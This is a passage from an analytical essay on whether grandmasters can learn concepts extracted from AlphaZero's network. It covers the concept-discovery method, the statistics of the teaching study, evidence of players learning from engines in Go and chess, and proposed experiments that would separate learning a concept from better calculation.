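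They also assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Let $z_t^+$ be the list of activations in one layer after $t$ plies of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the same list for an inferior line. A concept is a list of weights $v$, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives $v \cdot z$, which measures how strongly the concept is present. To find $v$, they solved

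$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. In words, this asks for the simplest set of weights that scores the preferred line at least as high as the inferior one at every ply. The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. This puts into practice the idea that a concept contains nothing irrelevant. (Read literally, a list of zeros meets every condition, so a working program must also demand some minimum difference.) If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

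Real activations don't come with labels, but suppose we knew that one tracks pressure on the enemy king and another tracks how freely the pieces can cross the board. In this invented example, after a few plies the two activations are 2 and 7 in the preferred line, and 6 and 3 in the inferior line. Giving the first activation a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1 scores the preferred line 7 and the inferior line 3, so the pieces' freedom to cross the board would explain the choice.

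A computer can solve this kind of problem reliably, but the solution may not mean much. Each of the two layers the researchers searched has 16,384 activations, and the lines from a single position supply comparatively few inequalities, so many different lists of weights could satisfy them, some by coincidence. They added more inferior lines to reduce this risk but still had to filter the results.

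### Teaching another network

The first filter tested whether a weaker network could learn the concept. For each $v$, Schut and colleagues looked for other positions in which the preferred line scored higher than an inferior one at every ply. They randomly split these examples into training and test sets.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose the latest version whose first choice of move agreed with the teacher's in fewer than 20% of the example positions, so it understood chess but usually missed these moves. Training adjusted the student's move probabilities $\pi_s$ towards the teacher's, $\pi_t$, by reducing

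$$\sum_{x \in \text{training set}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t(x) \,\|\, \pi_s(x)\big)$$

This sum is zero when the two networks give every move the same probability. The student's score was the share of test positions in which its first choice matched the teacher's. For comparison, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with the teacher's moves.

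Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more on its test positions than students trained on random examples. After 50 passes through a small training set, they reached a level on those positions that took AlphaZero another 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. They never trained on the test positions, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. This is good evidence for the third premise, that the reason for a move recurs in other positions, at least in a form that a network can use.

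This result is weaker evidence that each list of weights captures a separate idea, because the students trained on a concept also improved more than the comparison students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The concept examples were therefore better training material in general, perhaps because their best moves were harder to find. To isolate the concept, the comparison students would have to train on equally difficult examples of other concepts.

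Schut and colleagues report that their method of choosing the student eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The candidates included ideas that earlier versions of AlphaZero already knew and weights that fitted a single position by chance, so this figure is not the share of AlphaZero's surprising moves that depend on calculation.

A concept that passes this test may still be useless to a person. The student has the same design as its teacher, sees the teacher's probability for every legal move, and can repeat the lesson 50 times. It could learn to look a few plies ahead inside a single pass, as Jenner and colleagues found that Leela does. The teaching would count as successful because this ability would help in new positions, but a human player who studied the same examples might be unable to learn it.

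### Testing for novelty

The second filter tested whether an idea was new to people. The researchers ran positions from grandmaster games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and compared the activations. In the first of the two layers they searched, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In the second, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. AlphaZero's games therefore seemed to contain some features that the human games lacked.

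They then measured how well each set of games could account for a particular concept. If $u_i^h$ are the main directions in the human games and $u_i^a$ those in AlphaZero's, the novelty score with $k$ directions is

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2$$

Each term is the error that remains after rebuilding $v$ as closely as possible from those directions. A positive score means that the concept can be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

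The score compares games, so a plan that grandmasters understand but rarely choose could look novel. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, and that alone may make them easier to rebuild from those games. Grandmasters' performance before any teaching is better evidence of what people could not yet do.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The Lichess article *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues don't say which results are whose. Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. For each concept, they attempted four puzzles before the teaching and four new ones afterwards. The time allowances come from the 2023 version of the paper.

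1. **Baseline, two hours.** The grandmasters chose a move in each puzzle and explained their thinking.
2. **Study, one hour.** They saw the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's main line and a few variations.
3. **Test, two hours.** They chose moves in the new puzzles.

With 12 puzzles per phase, this comes to about ten minutes to solve each puzzle and five to study it. The grandmasters got no name or description for any concept, so they had to work out what the examples had in common. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

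| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +6 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | +21 |

(The journal version prints the fourth grandmaster's second score as 7 out of 15, but 7 out of 16 fits both the gain of 6 points reported there and the 44% in the earlier version.)

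Before the teaching, some of the world's strongest players missed three quarters of the puzzles, with about ten minutes for each, so these moves were hard for people to find regardless of what the novelty score measures.

### How certain the improvement is

If all 104 answers were independent, the standard error of the overall improvement would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{52} + \frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{52}} \approx 0.09$$

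The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 3 to 39 percentage points. So the grandmasters' improvement probably wasn't just luck, but it could be anywhere from very small to very large.

Even that interval may be too narrow, because answers from the same player are likely to be related. Treating each grandmaster as a single observation gives an average gain of 22 points, with an interval from about −1 to 46. The result also depends heavily on the first grandmaster, who accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. The other three together improved from 33% to 48%, a gain of 15 points, with an interval from about −6 to 36 if their answers were independent.

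Schut and colleagues also break the results down by concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Given those counts and the total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error can't be below 0.32. At 0.32 the average gain would still be statistically significant, with an interval from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

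The results for individual concepts mean very little. On one concept, a grandmaster improved from 0 out of 4 puzzles to 2 out of 4, and the researchers suggest that humans can learn this concept. But a player who learned nothing and had a 36% chance of solving any puzzle, the average over both phases, would gain two or more puzzles on a concept about one time in eight. Among 13 concepts, we would expect one or two such gains by luck.

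### Other ways to score higher

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate learning a concept from the effects of practice. By the test phase, the grandmasters had already spent three hours with AlphaZero's puzzles and knew that the natural move was often wrong. That knowledge helps even without any new concept, because ruling out the most natural of four plausible moves raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

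Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that top players should be less susceptible to such priming than weaker players because they routinely search for non-obvious ideas when they analyse. This is reasonable, but the first grandmaster scored 0 out of 12, which a change of approach alone could have improved. Players in a real game also aren't told when a position has a surprising solution.

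Differences in puzzle difficulty are a smaller problem. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, so neither phase was likely to be systematically easier. With four puzzles per concept, one phase could well have been easier by chance, but the confidence intervals account for most of that.

The scoring could have distorted the results in either direction. A grandmaster who learned which moves AlphaZero tends to choose would score higher without necessarily playing better chess, while one who found an equally good alternative to AlphaZero's move would get no credit.

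The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the grandmasters got better at calculating. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* argues that strong players often know an idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. The study phase consisted of AlphaZero's own lines, so it may have shown the grandmasters where to keep calculating, for example after a sacrifice they would normally dismiss. That habit could help them in new positions, but it would be a general improvement in how they search and wouldn't show that they had learned any of the 13 concepts.

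The study could also understate what people can learn. The grandmasters had only an hour to study, and Schut and colleagues say overthinking may have affected the scores. They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, so they can see why it rejects those moves.

Schut and colleagues call their study preliminary in the abstract and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. A later paper, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, cites the study without that caveat, as a case in which grandmasters applied concepts from an AI system after seeing only a few examples. There seems to be no published replication with a comparison group.

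### What Go professionals learned from engines

Many more players have learned from engines outside experiments. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reports that the quality was roughly constant for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to introduce new moves earlier in their games. New moves had tended to be worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but Shin and colleagues found that they became associated with better play afterwards.

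The timing of the improvement suggests that watching AlphaGo win wasn't enough to produce it. The writer Henrik Karlsson points out that it began about 18 months after the match with Lee Sedol, around the time the open-source engine Leela Zero came out. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an analysis of 1.3 million professional moves, found that players learned once they could observe an AI's reasoning and not only its moves. With an engine at home, players can see its expected lines and its evaluation of any alternative they try. They can also memorise its moves much more easily, so the timing can't show whether they learned from its reasoning or memorised its moves.

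Military service in South Korea provided a rough comparison group. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Go players in the army, who had no access to such an engine, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is better evidence that engines caused the improvement than a change over time would be, though army life may also have left less time for other kinds of practice.

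In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), Choi, Kang and colleagues analyzed 749,190 professional moves and found that quality improved most in the early stages of the game and that players' moves came closer to the engine's suggestions. In an earlier draft, Choi and colleagues also reported that players made fewer and smaller errors, and that younger players gained more than older ones.

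Choi and colleagues point out that uncertainty is highest early in the game, so a better sense of what matters should help most there. But memorised moves also help most in the opening. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that the rate at which professionals choose the same move as an AI has risen steeply since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying the AI's solutions and continuing to use them.

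A player who makes a move never seen before in human games may have memorised it from an engine. Positions too late in the game or too unusual for anyone to have prepared would provide more convincing evidence. If players who use engines also choose better moves there, they have learned something more general than a list of openings, although it could be better calculation rather than a new concept.

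### AlphaZero's influence on chess

Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta have studied whether top chess players adopted AlphaZero's ideas. In their abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces in *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they conclude that at least one did, namely Magnus Carlsen, who has achieved the highest classical rating in history. The blog lists what it sees as the main new ideas. Advancing the h-pawn is often better than people thought, and the pawn can be powerful once it reaches h6. Retreating the queen to the corner square a1 is occasionally better than it looks. Some openings popular in the early twentieth century, such as the Queen's Gambit, are very good.

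The advice about the h-pawn could be a transferable concept, because it applies in many openings and a player can use it in a position nobody has seen before. A preference for the Queen's Gambit is closer to a choice of what to memorise. Some examples from Carlsen's games are hard to classify. New In Chess reports that in 2019 he met Shakhriyar Mamedyarov's Grünfeld Defence with 7.Be3, AlphaZero's preferred move against that opening. A player can copy that move without understanding it, so the moves Carlsen made after his preparation ended would be better evidence of what he had learned.

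Marginal Revolution doubts that AlphaZero's ideas made much difference. It attributes far more of the general improvement in chess to the internet, which helped good players emerge. It also notes that Carlsen, who didn't lose a game in 2019, has lost some since. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. It also concerns how much the ideas improved play, but an idea can be new and learnable without winning many extra games.

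Broader data on game results can't settle the question either. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) compares classical chess games before and after the Covid interruption, during which Stockfish gained its neural network. When play resumed, players won, drew and lost at rates that higher-rated players had shown before the break, and the change was largest among lower-rated players. This fits the idea that players at every level learned from the new engine. But Ben-Moshe and Genesove couldn't observe who used it or separate its effect from other lasting changes in how people prepared and played.

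Players can also improve by training with a machine whose play contains no new ideas. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (2023) found that players in Western Europe performed better after commercial chess computers arrived there in 1977, and that players in the former Soviet Union partly caught up when they got the computers after 1989. Those machines were weak by modern standards and mainly provided an opponent that was always available. If players generally improve after an engine arrives, that is therefore weak evidence that they have learned its concepts.

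### An experiment to separate concepts from calculation

A better teaching experiment would take two concepts, A and B, and two groups of strong players. One group studies examples of A and the other studies equally surprising examples of B, with the same amount of time and the same number of variations. Everyone then takes both tests. If $s_{XY}$ is the score of the group taught concept $X$ on the test for concept $Y$, the effect of learning a particular concept is

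$$\frac{(s_{AA} - s_{BA}) + (s_{BB} - s_{AB})}{2}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group taught A scores 50% on test A and 38% on test B, while the group taught B scores 36% and 48%. Each group leads on the test of its own concept, by 14 and 10 percentage points, so the effect is $(14 + 10)/2 = 12$ points. Both groups take the same tests, so a difference in difficulty can't produce this result. A general benefit from practice or from distrusting natural moves can't produce it either, as long as the two sets of examples provide that benefit equally. Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster different concepts, so they could have made a small comparison of this kind by having the grandmasters try one another's test puzzles.

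There are too few world champions for a large study, but there are enough masters. Detecting a true effect of 10 percentage points, from 36% to 46%, with 80% probability would take about 190 answers from each group on each test. Sixteen players per group, each answering 12 positions per concept, would provide 192. The number of answers needed would be higher, because answers by the same player are related, as are answers to the same position. The experiment would also need several pairs of concepts before anyone could generalise from it.

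The time limit can help separate ideas from calculation. Players could write down a first choice after 20 seconds and a final choice after ten minutes. If the teaching improves the first choices, the idea probably helps players think of the move, because 20 seconds leaves little time to calculate. If only the final choices improve, the players may be calculating better, or they may have learned an idea that they need time to check.

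A further set of test positions could distinguish these two cases. Everyone would choose between the engine's move and the natural human move after seeing the main variations that follow each, so most of the calculation would already be done. If players still chose better in the positions that illustrate their own concept, they would have learned to judge the resulting positions differently. The grandmaster who rejected a4 after seeing Black's reply lacked this kind of judgement. If the advantage disappeared, and had never shown up in the 20-second choices either, better calculation would be the more likely explanation.

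The test positions should look unfamiliar, so that a player who has memorised the look of the examples would do poorly. Some could come from openings and pawn structures that never appeared in the examples, and others from Chess960 games. A player who understands why the moves work should still do better than the other group.

The tests should also include positions where the idea seems to apply but the natural move is better. Someone who has learned only to choose the strange-looking move will lose points there. Without such positions, researchers can't tell whether players know when to use the concept or are just following a rule of thumb.

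Finally, the scoring shouldn't depend on a single engine's first choice. Before the test, the researchers could have two unrelated engines evaluate every plausible move with a long search, then drop any position on which the engines disagreed. Players would lose points in proportion to how much worse their move is than the best one, so a move that is practically as good would get full credit.

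## Ideas that hold only when calculation confirms them

In many positions where engines and humans disagree, the engine's move may depend on both a concept and calculation. In several of the puzzles that Schut and colleagues gave to grandmasters, AlphaZero's move rests on an idea that strong players already know or can quickly understand, but the idea is right only because a specific line of moves works. Players can't tell whether to trust the idea without calculating that line, and they would probably never look at the line unless they already had the idea.

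### A pawn that moves one square

In one puzzle, the grandmaster played 9.Be3, which brings White's bishop into play and helps control the centre, as general principles recommend. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, two squares further along the same diagonal. In its expected line, Black moves a pawn from h7 to h6, attacking the bishop, which retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that the pawn is on h6.

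Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness in this way is a familiar idea. Pawns can't move backwards, so the weakness is permanent. The surprise comes later in the line:

| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 h6 | The bishop provokes the pawn |
| 10.Be3 O-O | The bishop retreats, and Black castles, which puts the king on g8 |
| 11.Nxd4 exd4 | White's knight takes a knight, and a pawn takes it back |
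| 12.Qxd4 Ng4 | White's queen takes that pawn, and Black's other knight jumps aside so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen |
| 13.hxg4 Bxd4 | White ignores the threat and takes the knight, and Black takes the queen |
| 14.Bxd4 | White takes the bishop |

By the traditional count, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth 7 together. Schut and colleagues still consider White better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the same captures happen with the pawn on h7, White is lost, probably because a king on g8 guards a pawn on h7 but not one on h6. Black's bishop guarded h6 until it took the queen, and White's pawn left the h-file when it captured on g4, so a rook could now attack along that file.

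The sacrifice matters even if it is never played. Black can avoid 12...Ng4, but then White is a pawn ahead. If the sacrifice didn't work, White couldn't safely take that pawn with the queen. Much of the value of the familiar idea of provoking a weakness therefore depends here on a line of eleven plies.

There is a more general reason for the detour. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* points out that after 9.Be3 Black can exchange knights, move the other knight off f6 and push a pawn to f5, reaching a good position. That push is less effective when Black's h-pawn is on h6. A player could choose 9.Bg5 for this reason without seeing the queen sacrifice, and the same reason could easily apply in other games. It is unclear how much each reason contributes to the move's advantage.

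### Quiet moves and sharp ones

Schut and colleagues assign another puzzle to the same concept, the one in which a grandmaster called the pawn advance to b4, in front of White's own king on b1, "not natural". AlphaZero first makes a small queen move, 21.Qd2. Five moves later in its expected line, White advances the pawn and lets Black's queen take it with check. White then gives up a knight and another pawn. By the end, White's queen, a rook and a bishop have gathered on the queenside, both of Black's rooks are at the opposite edge of the board, and White is better. The line is 23 plies long, which matches the longest line that any of Gobet's players calculated aloud.

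A player can choose 21.Qd2 without seeing the whole line. The grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's line gave ordinary reasons for the move. The queen keeps a knight out of e4, protects f4 and may be better placed if White later plays b4. The queen can also move back if the plan looks wrong. The player can postpone the decision about b4 until 13 plies of the line remain. That decision is harder to reverse, because the pawn is gone and the king has lost some of its shelter.

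In a third puzzle, AlphaZero plays 31.Qa1, moving the queen to a corner, where it can reach at most 21 squares, compared with 27 from the centre. According to Schut and colleagues, a grandmaster thought the move too risky without the tactical justification. The objection is sensible for someone deciding at the board, because a player who can't work out the tactics still faces the risk. AlphaZero can check far more lines, and as its drawing move 58...g4 showed, it doesn't account for which side will find a position harder to play.

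The human move can also be the one that depends more on calculation. In the 18.f3 puzzle, the human chose the more forcing move, Bxh7, which sacrifices a bishop for a pawn that usually shelters a castled king. It is one of the oldest attacking ideas in chess. AlphaZero moved a pawn one square to f3. The sacrifice needs the attack to succeed, while the quiet pawn move gives up nothing. Proving that f3 is better still takes calculation, because it requires finding Black's best defence to the sacrifice. The human clearly knew the attacking idea but may have misjudged whether it applied.

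### Idea, applicability and confirmation

A player who misses one of these moves may lack the idea, the judgement of when it applies, or the calculation that confirms it. Ciancarini and Pareschi find a similar division in the history of chess thinking. They treat principles and patterns as reusable knowledge, and reasoning as the way to decide whether that knowledge is relevant to a position. They credit the grandmaster Alexander Kotov, in his 1971 book *Think Like a Grandmaster*, with a procedure in which players pick candidate moves and then analyse a tree of variations. This procedure made judging a position and calculating from it separate steps.

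| Idea | A possible rule for when it applies | What calculation has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Provoke a pawn to h6 | Black will be unable to guard the pawn later | White gets enough for the queen |
| Push a pawn in front of one's own king | The opponent's rooks are too far away to help | The attack succeeds despite the lost material |
| Sacrifice a bishop on h7 | Enough attacking pieces can reach the king | Black has no good defence |

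The rules in the middle column are guesses, since the grandmasters received examples without rules. Yet people and AlphaZero may differ most in these rules. Schut and colleagues speculate that people have fixed expectations about which concepts apply in a position, how important they are and how they combine. AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

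Teaching the idea without the judgement may not improve play, and can even make it worse. Suppose an idea seems to apply in a set of positions but really works in only a fraction $q$ of them. It gains an average of $g$ points where it works and loses $l$ points where it doesn't. If a player uses it in a fraction $h$ of the positions where it works and a fraction $f$ of the others, the average effect, compared with never using it, is

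$$q\,h\,g - (1-q)\,f\,l$$

With invented numbers, let the idea work 30% of the time, gain 0.10 points when it works and lose 0.20 when it fails:

| Player | Uses it where it works | Uses it where it fails | Effect over 100 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the idea | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Knows the idea but not when it applies | 100% | 100% | −11 points |
| Has fairly good judgement | 80% | 10% | +1 point |
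| Can check every case | 100% | 0% | +3 points |

This player gains only by using the idea at least 4.7 times as often where it works as where it fails. If telling those cases apart takes a search too long for a person, the best policy is not to use the idea, so the player has learned something true but plays as before. This depends on the risk, however. A move such as 21.Qd2, which does little harm if the plan behind it fails, may be worth playing without checking everything.

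Experiments with language models suggest the same. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had two models, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, play through 100 Lichess puzzles with different kinds of help. At each turn, the researchers tried up to three replies to the model's move and continued with the one it answered worst, so knowing only the main line wasn't enough. Keywords for the relevant concepts, such as forks or king safety, typically made little difference. Descriptions based on a tree of Stockfish's moves helped, and the tree itself typically helped more.

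In one exception, the weaker gpt-oss-120b improved considerably when o3 turned the keywords into written advice. o3 plays better chess, so it may have worked out some of the moves that the keywords only hinted at. An earlier project, *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (2024), likewise found that language models played better when given both the long-term strategy and the short-term tactics behind candidate moves.

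This is only modest evidence about grandmasters. A keyword such as "fork" is much cruder than what a strong player might learn from a set of examples. Language models are also poor at checking variations on their own, while a grandmaster who gets a hint can often do the missing calculation.

### The counterfactual test

One way to find out whether a move depends on a particular line is to make that line fail and see whether the engine still prefers the move:

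1. Find the line that seems to justify the move, and a detail of the board that the line needs.
2. Change that detail so that the line fails. The move must remain legal, and general features such as space and material should stay the same.
3. Search the new position with the same effort, and compare the engine's move with the human one again.
4. As a control, make equally small changes that leave the line intact.

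If the engine still prefers the move when the line fails, something else must support the move, and that support may be more general. If the engine stops preferring the move when the line fails but still prefers it after the control changes, the move probably depended on the line.

For example, if the pawn on h6 were put back on h7 just before White's queen captures on d4, the engine should no longer choose the capture, since the same line would leave White lost. This would show that the capture depends on the pawn's position, but it wouldn't test 9.Bg5, because the pawn is still on h7 when White plays that move. Testing 9.Bg5 would require spoiling the queen sacrifice in another way, such as giving Black an extra piece to guard h6 and White a harmless one to balance it. If the engine still ranked 9.Bg5 above 9.Be3, making the push to f5 less effective might be reason enough for the move.

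The test has a serious flaw, because the changed detail may be part of the concept. Moving the pawn from h6 to h7 makes the line fail, but it also removes the weakness that 9.Bg5 was meant to create. The failure could mean that the move depends on calculation, since the line needed this detail, or that it rests on a concept about exactly this detail, a pawn near the king that Black can't guard. The engine's choice not to capture fits both explanations, so a preference that survives the change is more informative than one that disappears.

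Small changes also tend to alter more of the position than intended. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) rejects explanations based on altered boards because moving a single piece usually changes the nature of a chess position. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) describes an experiment that shifted one king or pawn in 25 puzzles. The language model chose a different move in 96% of the altered versions. The experiment did not try to preserve the solutions, and an engine might be less erratic. Still, the result shows why the control changes are necessary, since we can learn little about the line from a lost preference if almost any change alters the choice.

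Some methods choose their changes to a position more carefully than others. *Explain Your Move* (2019) removes one piece at a time to see which pieces Stockfish's choice depends on, but each removal also changes the balance of material. Cruz required the original best move to remain legal, the position to become only slightly worse, and the network's move probabilities to stay broadly similar. Jenner and colleagues used a weaker network to find changes that are hard to notice. This network gives a rough check that the position still looks the same to a player who relies on general features. But it may not have learned the relevant concept, so a detail that does not affect its output could still be part of that concept.

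Testing several changes to the position would reveal more than testing one. A researcher could guard the h6 pawn, expose the king in some other way with the pawn on h7, or block the diagonal from White's bishop to the king, then have an engine check whether the queen sacrifice works in each version. If it works whenever Black has an unguarded pawn next to an exposed king, players can learn that rule. If the results follow no pattern that a person could use, the condition lies outside Michie's human window, and players have to calculate each case.

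### Knowledge or a description after the fact

People can't search everything, so an idea that helps them choose what to search can be worth knowing, even if only search can show when it applies. In the line after 9.Bg5, many players would stop calculating once Black can win the queen. Someone who knows that a pawn on h6 can change the evaluation has a reason to look a few plies further. Ciancarini and Pareschi note that Claude Shannon drew a related distinction in 1950 between programs that search all moves fairly evenly and programs that concentrate on promising ones.

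Schut and colleagues offer another argument for calling such ideas concepts. Any description in words will resemble ideas people already have, since words refer to existing ideas. The new part may be the particular arrangements of pieces in which familiar ideas work together. On this view, the idea behind 9.Bg5 can be new even though players have long known how to provoke a weakness.

The opposing view is that an idea only describes moves after the fact if nobody can recognise its exceptions. "Provoke a weakness when it will matter" is always good advice, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 9.Bg5 and 9.Be3. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 as one that uses tactical motifs and the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals. That description would fit many well-played games, and they concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two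 puzzles have in common. When they compared the concept with ideas that people had already labelled, they found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, neither of which helps a player decide when to give up a queen.

Some readers of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raised the same objection in the comments. One could find no common theme in the two positions and asked whether something nobody can articulate is really a concept. Others replied that players can act on ideas they can't put into words, and that more examples might make the theme clearer. The grandmasters scored higher after studying unlabelled examples, but practice or better calculation could also explain the improvement.

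Explanations that are too general can also persist when the move changes. In the experiment with altered puzzles, *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* reports that the language model almost always chose a different move, but its explanations kept some of the same phrases and strategic templates.

Recording which moves players consider could help to settle the matter. Strong players could think aloud before and after studying examples of the idea, both in positions where it works and in similar-looking ones where it fails. If they then examine the engine's move more often and choose it mainly where it works, the idea has guided their calculation, which supports calling it knowledge. If they choose the move just as readily where it fails, they have learned to describe the idea but not when it applies. A comparison group could receive only the advice to examine one move per position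 that seems to lose material. If this helps as much as studying the examples, the specific idea has added nothing to a general reminder to calculate.

Players could also judge whether the sacrifice works on the altered boards from the counterfactual test. If it works on half of 40 new boards, a player who guesses has about a 4% chance of getting 26 or more right. A player who reached that score with 20 seconds per board would probably have learned to recognise when the idea applies. If a player still scored no better than chance with ten minutes per board, knowing the idea wouldn't help that player decide when to use it.
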